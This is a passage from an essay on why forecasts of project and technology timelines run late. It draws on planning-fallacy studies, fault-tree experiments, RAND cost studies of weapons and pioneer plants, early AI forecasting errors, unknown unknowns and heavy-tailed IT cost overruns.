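Remembering past experience alone barely reduced the students' bias. Applying that experience to the task removed the bias but left the errors just as large. Buehler and colleagues concede that imagining a slower scenario may have removed the bias, whether or not the scenario came from past experience. The students remembered usually finishing about one day before a deadline, but this time they finished earlier, so predictions based strictly on their usual habits would have been far too pessimistic.

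Finally, 123 other students predicted when members of the control group would finish. Their average guess was 8.5 days, which was 1.7 days too long, so Hofstadter's law did not hold when these students forecast other people's work.

These experiments show that people can be too optimistic even when they aren't lying or facing new technology. But they are weaker evidence about engineering than they look. The tutorial took about an hour, so a student who finished two days late had mainly misjudged when they would do it, not how long it would take. A team that works full time on one machine has less opportunity to make that mistake.

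### What the rival explanations predict

Several other explanations also account for early dates, and in principle we can tell them apart.

| Explanation | Why dates are too early | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | People plan the task and neglect similar past tasks | Early dates even when nobody gains from them |
| Biased memory | People remember past tasks as shorter than they were | Written records help, but recollection does not |
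| Deliberate understatement | Promoters want approval or money | Private forecasts are later than public ones |
| Selection | Funders pick the most favourable estimates | Forecasts for rejected projects lean the other way |
| Plain error | Complex projects are hard to estimate | Misses in both directions |

Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people have useful memories but neglect them. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed in 2005 that people do consult their memories, but that the memories are wrong. In an origami experiment, students who had looked at the instructions for folding three paper rabbits expected the job to take 20 minutes, but it took them 11. Other students, who guessed only afterwards, thought they had spent 10 minutes but had spent 13.5. In further tests, people's predictions also became too short once they had practised.

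People can therefore overestimate how long an unfamiliar task will take, so novelty doesn't always lead to optimism. But making a paper rabbit with instructions and a finished sample is only mildly unfamiliar.

Task length also matters. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks that took between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. A general habit of optimism would not produce that pattern. Technology projects are long, which would suggest underestimation, but tasks of up to 15 minutes are weak evidence about projects that take years.

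If memory is the problem, accurate records should improve predictions. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told people how long a task had taken, either for themselves or for others, and their predictions improved in all three experiments. Buehler's students, who had only their recollections, became less biased but no more accurate. Faulty memory probably explains less of the delay in large public works, because the agencies that build them can look up how long the last one took.

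### Deliberate understatement and selection

Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of planning, has the harshest explanation. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he and two co-authors examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. They found that the cost estimates used to decide whether to build were systematically too low, and concluded that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying". Flyvbjerg's main argument is that honest mistakes would be split more evenly between overestimates and underestimates. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, a later paper with a larger dataset, also found biased estimates for public investments.

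Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that this argument is flawed. Suppose an insurer asks five developers how long they would need to build a program that reads claims. Each would actually need four years, but they honestly estimate 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years, so the average estimate is exactly right. If the insurer hires the developer who said two years, the program will arrive two years late. If it hires the three with the shortest estimates, they will be one year late on average. The average delay disappears only if it hires all five.

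Economists call this the winner's curse. Forecasts are unbiased if the differences between forecast and true payoffs average zero across all the candidate projects. But if a higher forecast makes a project more likely to go ahead, the forecasts for the chosen projects will be too high on average. Stricter selection makes this overestimate larger. Choosing by forecast is still worthwhile, because the chosen projects are better on average than projects picked at random.

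Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence that promoters lie, but argue that a run of late or costly projects can't prove it. Selection can't explain every late project either, since Buehler's students finished late even though nobody had chosen them for predicting early finish dates.

Lying and selection can also reinforce each other. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, argues that the worst infrastructure gets built. When funders favour the projects that look best on paper, they reward the promoters who exaggerated most, so honest promoters have to exaggerate too or lose funding.

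### Plain error in complex projects

Another group of researchers doubts that there is much bias to explain. *The cost performance of transportation projects* (Love, Sing and colleagues, 2019) examined about US$14 billion of transport projects in Hong Kong. Some 47% missed their approved budgets, and the estimates were too high for some projects and too low for others. *On de-bunking "fake news" in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) goes further and argues that the evidence for the planning fallacy in large projects comes from flawed methods.

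Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, had already accused this side of flawed methods, including unrepresentative samples, missing outliers and inconsistent starting points. The starting point matters because estimates look much more accurate when overruns are counted from the final go-ahead than from the first plan. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 Swedish road and rail investments through successive national plans. Estimated costs rose by 28% on average when a project moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next, but by only about 7% after the final go-ahead.

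The Swedish averages also mostly reflect a minority of projects with enormous increases, since the most common change during planning was close to zero. Similarly, many students in the thesis data finished within five or ten days of their best estimate, while a smaller number finished very late. This pattern looks more like what happens when every plan leaves out unlikely problems and a few projects run into several of them. If planners just underestimated every project slightly, the overruns would be more uniform.

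Eliasson thinks complexity and bias work together. Early estimates are bound to be uncertain, but Sweden hardly ever drops a project once it is in the national plan. Promoters therefore have a reason to understate costs early on, and projects whose estimates were too low by chance still go ahead. In *Major Project Risk Management* (2021), Chapman and Quang found that people who study complexity and people who study the inside view rarely consider the two causes together. Some of the opponents have since moved closer. Ika, Love and two colleagues concluded in *Bias versus error* (2023) that error and bias together best explain poor performance.

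Bias seems to me to explain overruns in public works only if the word covers both honest optimism and lying, which Cantarelli, in *Kahneman's legacy in project management*, treats as separate versions of the planning fallacy. They need different remedies, because a list of past delays may help an honest planner, but a dishonest one already knows about them. Most of this evidence is also about cost, and projects can go over budget without being late.

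### People who sell AI

The incentive explanation also applies readily to AI. A start-up that promises investors a product in two years will usually raise money more easily than one that promises it in eight. A laboratory that expects AGI soon has a better case for building expensive data centres. If investors prefer start-ups with the earliest dates, that selection would make funded start-ups late even if every founder were honest.

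Some of the forecasts with the earliest dates come from people with a stake in AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI many years sooner than the researchers in Katja Grace's 2023 survey expected machines to outdo people at every task. Different definitions and three years of progress since the survey explain part of that gap.

The usual reply is that insiders also know more, since they see models before release and know how much computing power the next ones will get. We would expect an early date from a salesman, but also from someone who has seen good results that the public hasn't.

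The record so far doesn't settle why some people forecast near dates for AI. The subject experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament did better than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks but worse on the cost of hydrogen. They may have had better information about AI, or they may tend to predict fast progress in general and have been lucky on AI. Some near dates also come from people with no AI product to sell, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now publishes forecasts at the AI Futures Project.

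A company's private schedules would be much better evidence than its leaders' interviews. If the private dates were later than the public ones, that would suggest salesmanship. If they matched, the leaders would be sincere but could still be wrong in the same way as Kahneman's textbook team.

### What the planning fallacy leaves unexplained

The students in Buehler's study took about 1.6 times as long to finish their theses as they had predicted, which is close to the average schedule overrun of the weapons systems in the RAND study. A tendency that affects both kinds of project about equally can help explain why predicted dates are generally too early, but it can't explain why the cost estimates in the RAND study were much further off for the most novel systems than for the least novel.

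The planning fallacy also concerns predictions about a person's own work. The students who predicted when someone else would finish were too cautious. The fallacy therefore fits a developer who promises a product by spring better than an analyst who predicts what a whole industry will do. It also doesn't explain the survey forecasts that put AI's mathematical results decades too late.

The usual way to correct the inside view is to look at past cases, but there are few for a technology that nobody has built. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts have almost no past cases to draw on, such as a forecast of when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found. Fox could think of other textbook teams, but someone who tried in 1960 to predict when a machine would first be able to do any human job had no earlier machines of that kind to look up, so ignoring past cases can't fully explain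 the mistake.

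## Why unfamiliar technical problems look easier than they are

People who plan a new kind of machine have few similar projects to look up, so they have to judge from a description how hard each part will be to build. Psychological experiments and engineering records suggest that they usually underestimate the difficulty.

### Problems missing from the list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how often a reactor might fail, and someone has to decide which branches to include. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (first published in 1978), tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

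Their tree showed why a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. People imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start and estimated how many delays belonged to each branch. Some saw a shortened tree with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told them that the named branches probably didn't cover everything, so they should have counted delays from the missing causes under "all other problems". The same three researchers report the results in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

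| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The full-tree figures come from separate groups of 93 students and 13 mechanics. The last column adds the shares those groups gave to "all other problems" and to the branches the other groups never saw.

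On the same shortened tree, the students moved about a sixth of the missing problems into "all other". The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about two fifths, so they still failed to account for more than half. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to what was missing as laypeople, which seems a little harsh, although the groups of mechanics were too small to measure the difference well.

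In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This result matters more for forecasting because it suggests that planners who list few obstacles will expect less trouble overall. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. Engineers can split up a problem they know well, but they usually list a problem nobody has studied as a single item.

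The experiment didn't measure how often cars really fail to start for each reason. The last column shows only what would have been consistent with the full-tree groups' estimates, which could have been wrong too.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error. The first was availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and faulty spark plugs come to mind less easily when nobody has mentioned the ignition. The second was ambiguity, since someone might count a starter fault as a battery problem. The third was credibility, because people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. They varied how believable the cover story was, and separately watched people come up with causes and sort causes into branches. They found that availability was the general problem. Ambiguity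 made it worse when the tree's designers couldn't remove it, and credibility explained none of the error.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes a rival explanation, in which people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. For the car tree, an equal share is 14% with seven categories and 25% with four. If this is right, planners could remember every missing problem and still allow too little for them, because "all other problems" is only one category on the list. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible too.

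Trying to think of more problems can even backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who came up with more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. Finding many reasons felt difficult, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few were left. People who knew little about the subject relied on this feeling, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. Nearly everyone knows little about a really new technology, so asking a team to list its unknowns could lead it to underestimate how many it has missed.

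### Knowing what a part does

People also overrate how well they understand the things on the list. Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, guesses that most people would say they understand how a refrigerator works, but that few could explain it step by step. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain. The illusion was larger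 for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found it in experts and in children.

One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how radio waves work.

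Plans for new machines mostly describe parts by what they do, as with "Read the handwriting" on the insurance developers' schedule. A developer who can state exactly what a part must do may feel that they more or less know how to build it. Writing out the mechanism would be an easy way to test that feeling, but the developer would have no expert's account to check it against. Rozenblit and Keil could show their participants one for a zip, but no expert can give one for a machine that nobody has built. Their participants rated their understanding and never predicted how long anything would take, so the link between this illusion and early forecasts is plausible but untested.

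Experts can be overconfident even about a single quantity in their own field. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128. This result shows that the engineers were overconfident, but it does not show whether they were optimistic, because a range can miss on either side.

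### First steps in AI

Hubert Dreyfus, who forecast in 1965 that enthusiasm for AI would fade, later described the first-step fallacy, an idea he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People commit it when they assume that an early success is the start of a continuous path to the goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

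Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, from around 1970, shows how the mistake happens. It could follow typed English instructions to move coloured blocks around a simulated table and answer questions about what it had done. Some researchers hoped to reach ordinary language by building larger worlds of this kind. But SHRDLU worked because its world was so small that Winograd could write down everything that mattered about it, which nobody could do for a kitchen or a conversation. Its success was therefore very weak evidence of how far away ordinary language was. Kahneman's team made a similar mistake when it extrapolated from the easy first chapters of its textbook.

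In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play draughts or do well on intelligence tests at an adult level, but that it was hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Animals have been improving at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and we do these things so well that we don't notice the work involved. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so we are still bad at it and find it difficult. A forecaster who ranks tasks by how much effort they take a person will therefore get some of them in the wrong order.

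The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collected four such mistakes in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. Two of them are close to the ideas of Dreyfus and Moravec. People think that progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence, and they assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. The third is the use of flattering names, which Drew McDermott had earlier called "wishful mnemonics". If researchers name a routine UNDERSTAND, or a test "reading comprehension", people easily forget to ask whether it involves any understanding. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, because in both cases a label for what a part is supposed to do takes the place of an explanation of how it works. The fourth is the belief that only the brain, and not the rest of the body, contributes to intelligence.

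Later results have weakened some of these arguments. In 1960 Bar-Hillel considered a short story in which a boy finds his toy box in "the pen". He argued that no imaginable program would let a computer work out that the pen was an enclosure and not a writing tool. Language models now do this easily. They also do well on a set of harder puzzles named after Winograd, which ask, for example, what was too big when a trophy didn't fit in a suitcase. By 2019 the best models got about 90% of the original set right. Mitchell and others doubted that such scores showed real understanding. Their doubt is reasonable as a point about minds, but a forecaster who had said that machines could not do the task for decades would still have been wrong.

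Moravec's paradox has held up better for robots, which still couldn't cope with an ordinary home when Brooks graded his forecasts in 2026. Whether it holds for language depends on the version. In the first version, skills that feel effortless are the hard ones to automate. Understanding speech feels as effortless as seeing, so language should have been very hard. In the second, difficulty depends on a skill's evolutionary age, and language is recent enough that it should have been easier than walking. Many people remember only the first version, which was a poor guide to progress in language.

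The first-step fallacy is a real error, because an early success doesn't show how far away the goal is. But that doesn't mean the goal is far away. Someone who dismissed the language models of 2020 as no real progress would have been badly surprised within three years. Researchers who expected AI to need decades to prove important theorems also underestimated progress, the opposite of the mistake SHRDLU's admirers made. Famous cases can't show which mistake is more common. To find that out, we need projects with a written estimate, a known outcome and some measure of how new the technology was.

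### Cargo planes and missiles

RAND's study of 22 weapon systems has all three. Costs rose most for the systems that attempted the largest technical advance, and Marshall and Meckling found a similar pattern when they grouped the systems by type. The table shows the average ratio of the latest estimate of production cost to the earliest. Where it gives two figures, the two analysts adjusted differently for inflation and the number of units.

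| Type | Systems | Latest estimate divided by earliest |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo and tanker aircraft | 4 | 1.2 |
| Fighters | 9 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Bombers | 3 | 2.7 to 3.4 |
| Missiles | 6 | 4.1 to 6.4 |

Without those adjustments, the missiles cost an average of 17 times their early estimates, and one cost nearly 58 times its estimate. Much of that gap arose because the military bought far fewer missiles than planned, and small production runs cost more per unit. The military often cut its orders because the price had gone up.

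The cargo planes mostly used engines and other equipment already flying in other aircraft, and they didn't have to fly as fast or as far as bombers. The missiles needed computers that could steer without a person on board, and many needed a kind of engine that engineers had little experience with. Marshall and Meckling expected estimates for the next generation of missiles to be about as accurate as those for fighters and bombers, because the technology would no longer be new.

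Selection may explain part of cargo planes' good record. The Air Force could buy commercial aircraft instead, so only military designs with roughly competitive costs got far enough to appear in the data.

New technology also made the errors more varied. Among the ten systems with large advances, some cost no more than the early estimate, while the worst cost 7 times as much by one analyst's figures and almost 15 times as much by the other's. Estimates for three of the ten looked accurate mainly because the earliest surviving ones dated from fairly late in development. Without those three systems, the average increase is 4.4 to 6.7 times, rather than 3.4 to 5 times.

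Marshall and Meckling say that forecasts of when a weapon would be ready were also more accurate for less ambitious projects. But they don't sort their ten late systems by ambition, so readers can't check this claim against their data.

Forecasts of performance were much more accurate. Most of the 22 systems fell short in some respect, often reliability, but the shortfalls were usually small compared with the cost overruns and delays. Contractors faced heavier penalties for missing a performance target than for being late or expensive, so when an electronic component didn't work, they spent more money or moved the date back. Engineers who predicted a machine's performance roughly correctly could therefore still be wrong by years about when it would reach that performance.

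### Forty industrial plants

In the late 1970s, the US Department of Energy wanted to know why the expected cost of making synthetic fuel from coal and shale kept rising. It paid RAND to study industrial plants that used new processes. For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected confidential records from 34 chemical, oil and minerals companies. They had 106 usable cost estimates for 40 plants, most of them the first of their kind.

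A company estimates the cost of a plant several times as the design advances, and engineers expect each estimate to be more accurate than the one before.

| When the company made the estimate | Estimates | Accuracy engineers expected | Average estimate as a share of actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | 7 | ±40% | 49% |
| Before the project was fully defined | 18 | ±30% | 62% |
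| Once the project was defined | 30 | ±20% | 78% |
| Engineering at least 30% complete | 27 | ±10% | 83% |
| Engineering nearly complete | 24 | ±5% | 93% |

These shares exclude the effects of unexpected inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and decisions to build a bigger or smaller plant. The 49% comes from only seven estimates, which varied widely, but the next group of 18 estimates was also far too low. The estimates were too low even though estimators commonly added a larger safety margin for new processes.

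Companies tended to blame outside events, but Merrow and colleagues found that these accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall. The researchers had expected environmental and safety rules to be a major cause, since the 1970s brought so many, and they admit that they were almost completely wrong. The rules were expensive, but estimators had anticipated most of them.

The best single measure of novelty was the share of a plant's estimated cost that was for technology nobody had used commercially. The higher that share, the further the estimate fell short of the actual cost, with a correlation of 0.53. Whether the company itself was new to the technology mattered much less, and that link was too weak to rule out chance. A firm using a process for the first time could presumably learn from others who had already run it. Connecting proven steps in a new way also had no clear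 effect on how accurate estimates were, which is surprising because engineers often blame trouble on getting parts to work together.

### The equation for two plants

Merrow and colleagues combined six measures into one equation, which predicts the estimated cost divided by the actual cost:

ratio = 1.12196 − 0.00297*N* − 0.02125*I* − 0.01137*S* + 0.00111*C* − *dP*

A ratio of 1 means that the estimate was exactly right, and 0.5 means that the plant cost twice the estimate. The letters stand for the following:

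- *N* is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on commercially unproven technology.
- *I* is a score from 0 to 5 for how much trouble the developers had with impurities building up in the process.
- *S* is the number of connected process steps.
- *C*, or inclusiveness, is the percentage of three easily forgotten items that the estimate covered: land, initial supplies and spare parts, and staff costs before opening.
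- *P* is project definition, which runs from 2 for a fully engineered plant on a well-studied site to 8 for a plant with no engineering and no site.
- *d* is 0.04011 if someone has already shown the process working at or near commercial scale, and 0.06361 if it is still in research and development.

Two imaginary plants each have 5 process steps and an inclusiveness of 50. (No real estimate could score exactly 50 on three items, but both plants get the same value, so it doesn't affect the comparison.) The first uses a proven process with no new technology, has no impurity problems and has a definition score of 4. The second is still in research and development, with 60% of its cost in new technology, an impurity score of 4 and a definition score of 6.

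| Term | Proven plant | Experimental plant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.1220 | 1.1220 |
| New technology | 0 | −0.1782 |
| Impurities | 0 | −0.0850 |
| Process steps | −0.0569 | −0.0569 |
| Inclusiveness | +0.0555 | +0.0555 |
| Project definition | −0.1604 | −0.3817 |
| **Ratio** | **0.96** | **0.48** |

If both estimates were $100 million, the proven plant would cost about $104 million and the experimental one about $210 million.

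Nearly half of the gap between the two ratios comes from project definition. A vague plan leads to a low estimate for any plant, and the effect is larger when the process is still experimental. If the company waits until the experimental process has left research and development and the definition score has improved to 4, the ratio rises to 0.70, so the plant will still cost about 1.4 times the estimate. The rest of the gap comes from the new technology and the impurities, which better planning of the site doesn't remove.

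The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratio, and its predictions were within 15 percentage points of the true figure for 100 of the 106 estimates. It would probably do worse on new plants, because Merrow and colleagues tested it on the same estimates they fitted it to. Many of the estimates also came from the same plant at different stages, so they provide less independent evidence than estimates from 106 separate plants would. Companies scored their impurity problems after building the plants, so hindsight may have affected the scores.

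### Why the errors lean one way

New technology makes estimates too low on average, as well as less certain. The bias is harder to explain, since some unfamiliar problems ought to turn out easier than expected. Marshall and Meckling thought this bias was the real puzzle in their data.

Merrow and colleagues argue that developers of a new process always miss some problems, and that fixing them nearly always means adding something to the plant rather than taking equipment out. The developers might need an extra unit to remove impurities, a more expensive metal that resists corrosion, or more storage to keep the plant going during repairs. Afterwards the problem looks obvious, and someone remarks, "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete." This explanation fits the fault-tree results, because an estimator who forgets a piece of equipment in effect prices it at zero.

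Choosing the lowest estimate could produce the same pattern even if nobody finds new problems easy. The insurer that hired the developer with the lowest of five honest estimates got its program two years late. Suppose the task is less familiar, so the estimates for the same four-year job are more spread out, at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 years. The average is still right, but the insurer that picks the lowest estimate waits three years longer than promised. Greater uncertainty leads to longer delays whenever buyers favour low estimates. Merrow's records cover only plants that companies went on to build, so we can't tell from them how accurate the estimates were for rejected plants.

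Incentives also mattered, since military contractors lost little by bidding low. Most worked under cost-plus contracts, which paid whatever a weapon cost to make plus a fee. But that doesn't explain why cost estimates were so much further off for missiles than for cargo planes, unless contractors found it easier to get away with a low bid when nobody knew what a weapon should cost.

The plants are useful evidence here because private companies built them, and their early cost estimates were also far too low. Some people still had reasons to understate costs. Plant owners told the researchers that they distrusted estimates from research groups, which wanted to sell their process and had little experience building plants. Owners usually reworked those estimates before relying on them.

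Both RAND studies are mainly about cost, and a plant can cost twice as much as planned and still open on time. The little that Merrow and colleagues report about time suggests that design mistakes cause delays late in a project. These mistakes rarely delayed construction, but companies discovered them when they switched the plant on. Companies usually allowed one to six months for start-up. Most plants finished it within four months, but the average was seven because a few took much longer, up to 34 months. More than half of the plants still missed their production targets in the second six months after start-up.

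## Unknown unknowns and what they do to a timeline

Merrow and colleagues argued that developers of a new industrial process always miss some problems. Engineers use the term "unknown unknown" for a factor that nobody has thought of. A known unknown is a question the forecaster knows is open, such as how long it will take to teach an insurance program to read handwriting.

The phrase "unknown unknowns" turned up occasionally from the 1950s and was common in US weapons development by the late 1960s. In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker sorted the technical problems of complex weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and by 1969 the industry had shortened the latter to "unk-unks". One example from aviation is the metal fatigue that caused crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner, in the 1950s. Many people associate the phrase with Donald Rumsfeld, who used it as US defence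 secretary in February 2002, when a reporter at a press briefing asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

### Kinds of ignorance

In *None too solid* (1993), an article on medical ignorance, the philosopher Ann Kerwin listed six kinds: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, errors, things people know without realising it, taboos, and facts too painful to admit. Later writers condensed her view into a table with two rows and two columns, which the psychologist Michael Smithson, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, uses as his starting point. Filled in with cases from planning, it looks like this:

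| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The planner is aware of it | Known known: the insurance program must read typed claims | Known unknown: how long handwriting will take |
| The planner is not aware of it | Unknown known: Seymour Fox knew that other textbook teams had taken many years, but didn't think of them when he made his estimate | Unknown unknown: the regulator will demand a written reason for every refused claim |

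Smithson points out that people can't name their own current unknown unknowns, because they would have to be aware of them already, but other people often can. The insurance regulator knew its own rule, so that obstacle was unknown only to the developers.

Smithson also counts false convictions as unknown unknowns, whereas Kerwin listed errors separately. Epic's developers had a false conviction if they believed their sepsis tool was accurate because it did well in internal tests. When people plan a schedule, a false conviction usually leads them to misjudge a task rather than omit it.

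In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight made a different distinction, using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. Anyone can calculate the odds of a die roll, and an insurer can count past fires, but a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has too few similar cases to count. Knight observed that business people estimate their chances anyway and act on how confident they feel. The manufacturer still knows which question he is trying to answer, so a known unknown can be uncertain in Knight's sense. For example, the time needed to write a handwriting program would be uncertain in this way if nobody had written one before.

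Rare disasters also differ from unknown unknowns. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate that the chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth in a given year is about one in a billion. Astronomers have thought of that event and estimated its probability. Unknown unknowns can be very likely; the insurance regulator, for example, was always going to ask for written reasons.

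### A probability for "none of the above"

Forecasters can't give an unknown unknown its own probability, because they would have to think of it first. This is awkward for standard decision theory, in which a person lists every way the world might turn out and divides all the probability among them. Any possibility left off the list gets a probability of zero.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson call this predicament limited awareness. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, they give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, which opened in 1904, when some people thought importing coal was a reasonable alternative. The people who chose hydropower did not consider the climate, which now looks like one of the best reasons for their choice. Steele and Stefánsson think decisions about new technology are especially prone to such omissions.

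One solution is to add a final item to the list for everything else. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) calls it "none of the above". In its example, a patient chooses between an established drug and a newly approved one that did better in tests. Each drug may succeed, fail, or do something that isn't on the list, such as causing an unforeseen side effect after years of use. Three possible results for each drug make nine combinations. The patient can describe four of them completely, and each of the other five includes at least one unknown result.

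Two people can bet that something outside the list of known results will happen, because both can see afterwards whether it did, but they can't settle a bet on a particular side effect that neither can describe. Karni and Vierø prove that if a person's choices among such bets meet certain consistency conditions, an observer can work out the probability that the person gives to the unlisted results. For example, a patient might bet that the new drug is more likely to succeed than the old one but still take the old one, for fear of what else the new one might do. These choices would be inconsistent if the patient thought success and failure were the only possible results.

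In an earlier paper, *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed that when a new possibility comes to light, the possibilities already on the list should keep their relative likelihoods. Suppose an insurance developer thinks there is a 48% chance that the main cause of delay will be handwriting, a 32% chance that it will be bad scans, and a 20% chance that it will be something not on the list. She then hears about the regulator and gives that cause 10%. If she still gives 20% to something else, 70% remains for the original two causes. Their ratio was three to two, so they now get 42% and 28%. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the same rule to someone who draws objects one at a time and occasionally finds a new kind.

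The developer can revise the 20% given to "something else". Karni and Vierø allow it to fall, as it did for explorers when each discovery left less of the Earth unexplored. It can also rise, as it did when the discovery of DNA's structure led biologists to questions they hadn't known to ask. A developer just surprised by one regulator may reasonably start to wonder about others.

Steele and Stefánsson don't accept the rule in general, and argue that new awareness can radically change a person's beliefs. In the insurance example, the demand for written reasons might make handwriting a bigger problem, because the program would have to quote the words it had read.

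Forecasters can use these theories to reason consistently about unlisted possibilities, but the theories don't supply a number for them. Past projects can help with that. RAND found that overruns were larger where more of the technology was new, even though nobody could have named the particular problems in advance.

### The hidden-obstacle model

A plan made by adding up a list of tasks will tend to be too early even if nobody is being optimistic. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

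1. The planned date allows time only for the tasks on the list.
2. Some tasks or obstacles are missing from the list.
3. Each missing item adds time.
4. Therefore the expected finish is later than the planned date.

The conclusion follows if the time estimates for the listed tasks are right on average. The fault-tree experiments are good evidence for the second premise, since even experienced mechanics failed to notice most of what was missing. Planners who add time for unlisted work make the first premise false, but their date will still be too early if they add too little.

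A made-up project shows how large the effect can be. Its listed tasks will take exactly 10 months, but an average of 4 unforeseen obstacles hold up the whole project, one after another. The number of obstacles follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The length of each delay follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median delay is 1 month and the standard deviation of the logarithm (σ) is 1, so about two thirds of the delays last between 11 days and 2.7 months.

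The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by *e*^(σ²/2), where *e* is about 2.718. The average delay is therefore 1.65 months, and the expected finish is

10 + (4 × 1.65) = 16.6 months.

The project meets its planned date only if no obstacle appears at all. The chance of that is *e*^(−4), or 1.8%.

The median finish is a little over 15 months, and just under one project in ten takes two years or more. With an average of one obstacle instead of four, the expected finish would be 11.6 months and the project would have a 37% chance of being on time. The delays would also be shorter if the team could work on other tasks while it dealt with an obstacle.

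### Why the average is worse than the typical case

In the made-up project, most obstacles cause short delays, but a few cause very long ones. The longest 10% of delays each last more than 3.6 months and together make up 39% of the total, so the mean delay is well above the median.

The length of the rare delays can matter more than the length of the typical one. If σ were 2 instead of 1, the median obstacle would still last one month, but the expected time to finish would be almost 40 months. A team could remember its usual delays accurately and still have very little idea of the average, because it might never have had one of the longest.

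A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme outcomes are common enough to pull the average well above the typical case. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found a heavy tail in the records of 5,392 information technology projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. They had both an estimated and an actual cost for 4,677 of these. The median project cost what its owners had estimated, but on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. In the worst case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

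The researchers fitted a power law to the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimates. On this curve, the chance that such a project costs more than *x* times its estimate is (*x*/2)^(−1.3). About 41% of the projects that go over twice their estimates also go over four times, and 41% of those go over eight times. With a bell curve, the proportion would shrink with each doubling, so a manager who assumed one would treat a cost of eight times the estimate as practically impossible.

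On the fitted curve, these 495 projects cost nearly nine times their estimates on average. They make up about a tenth of the sample, enough to explain why the mean is 1.8 when the median is 1.0.

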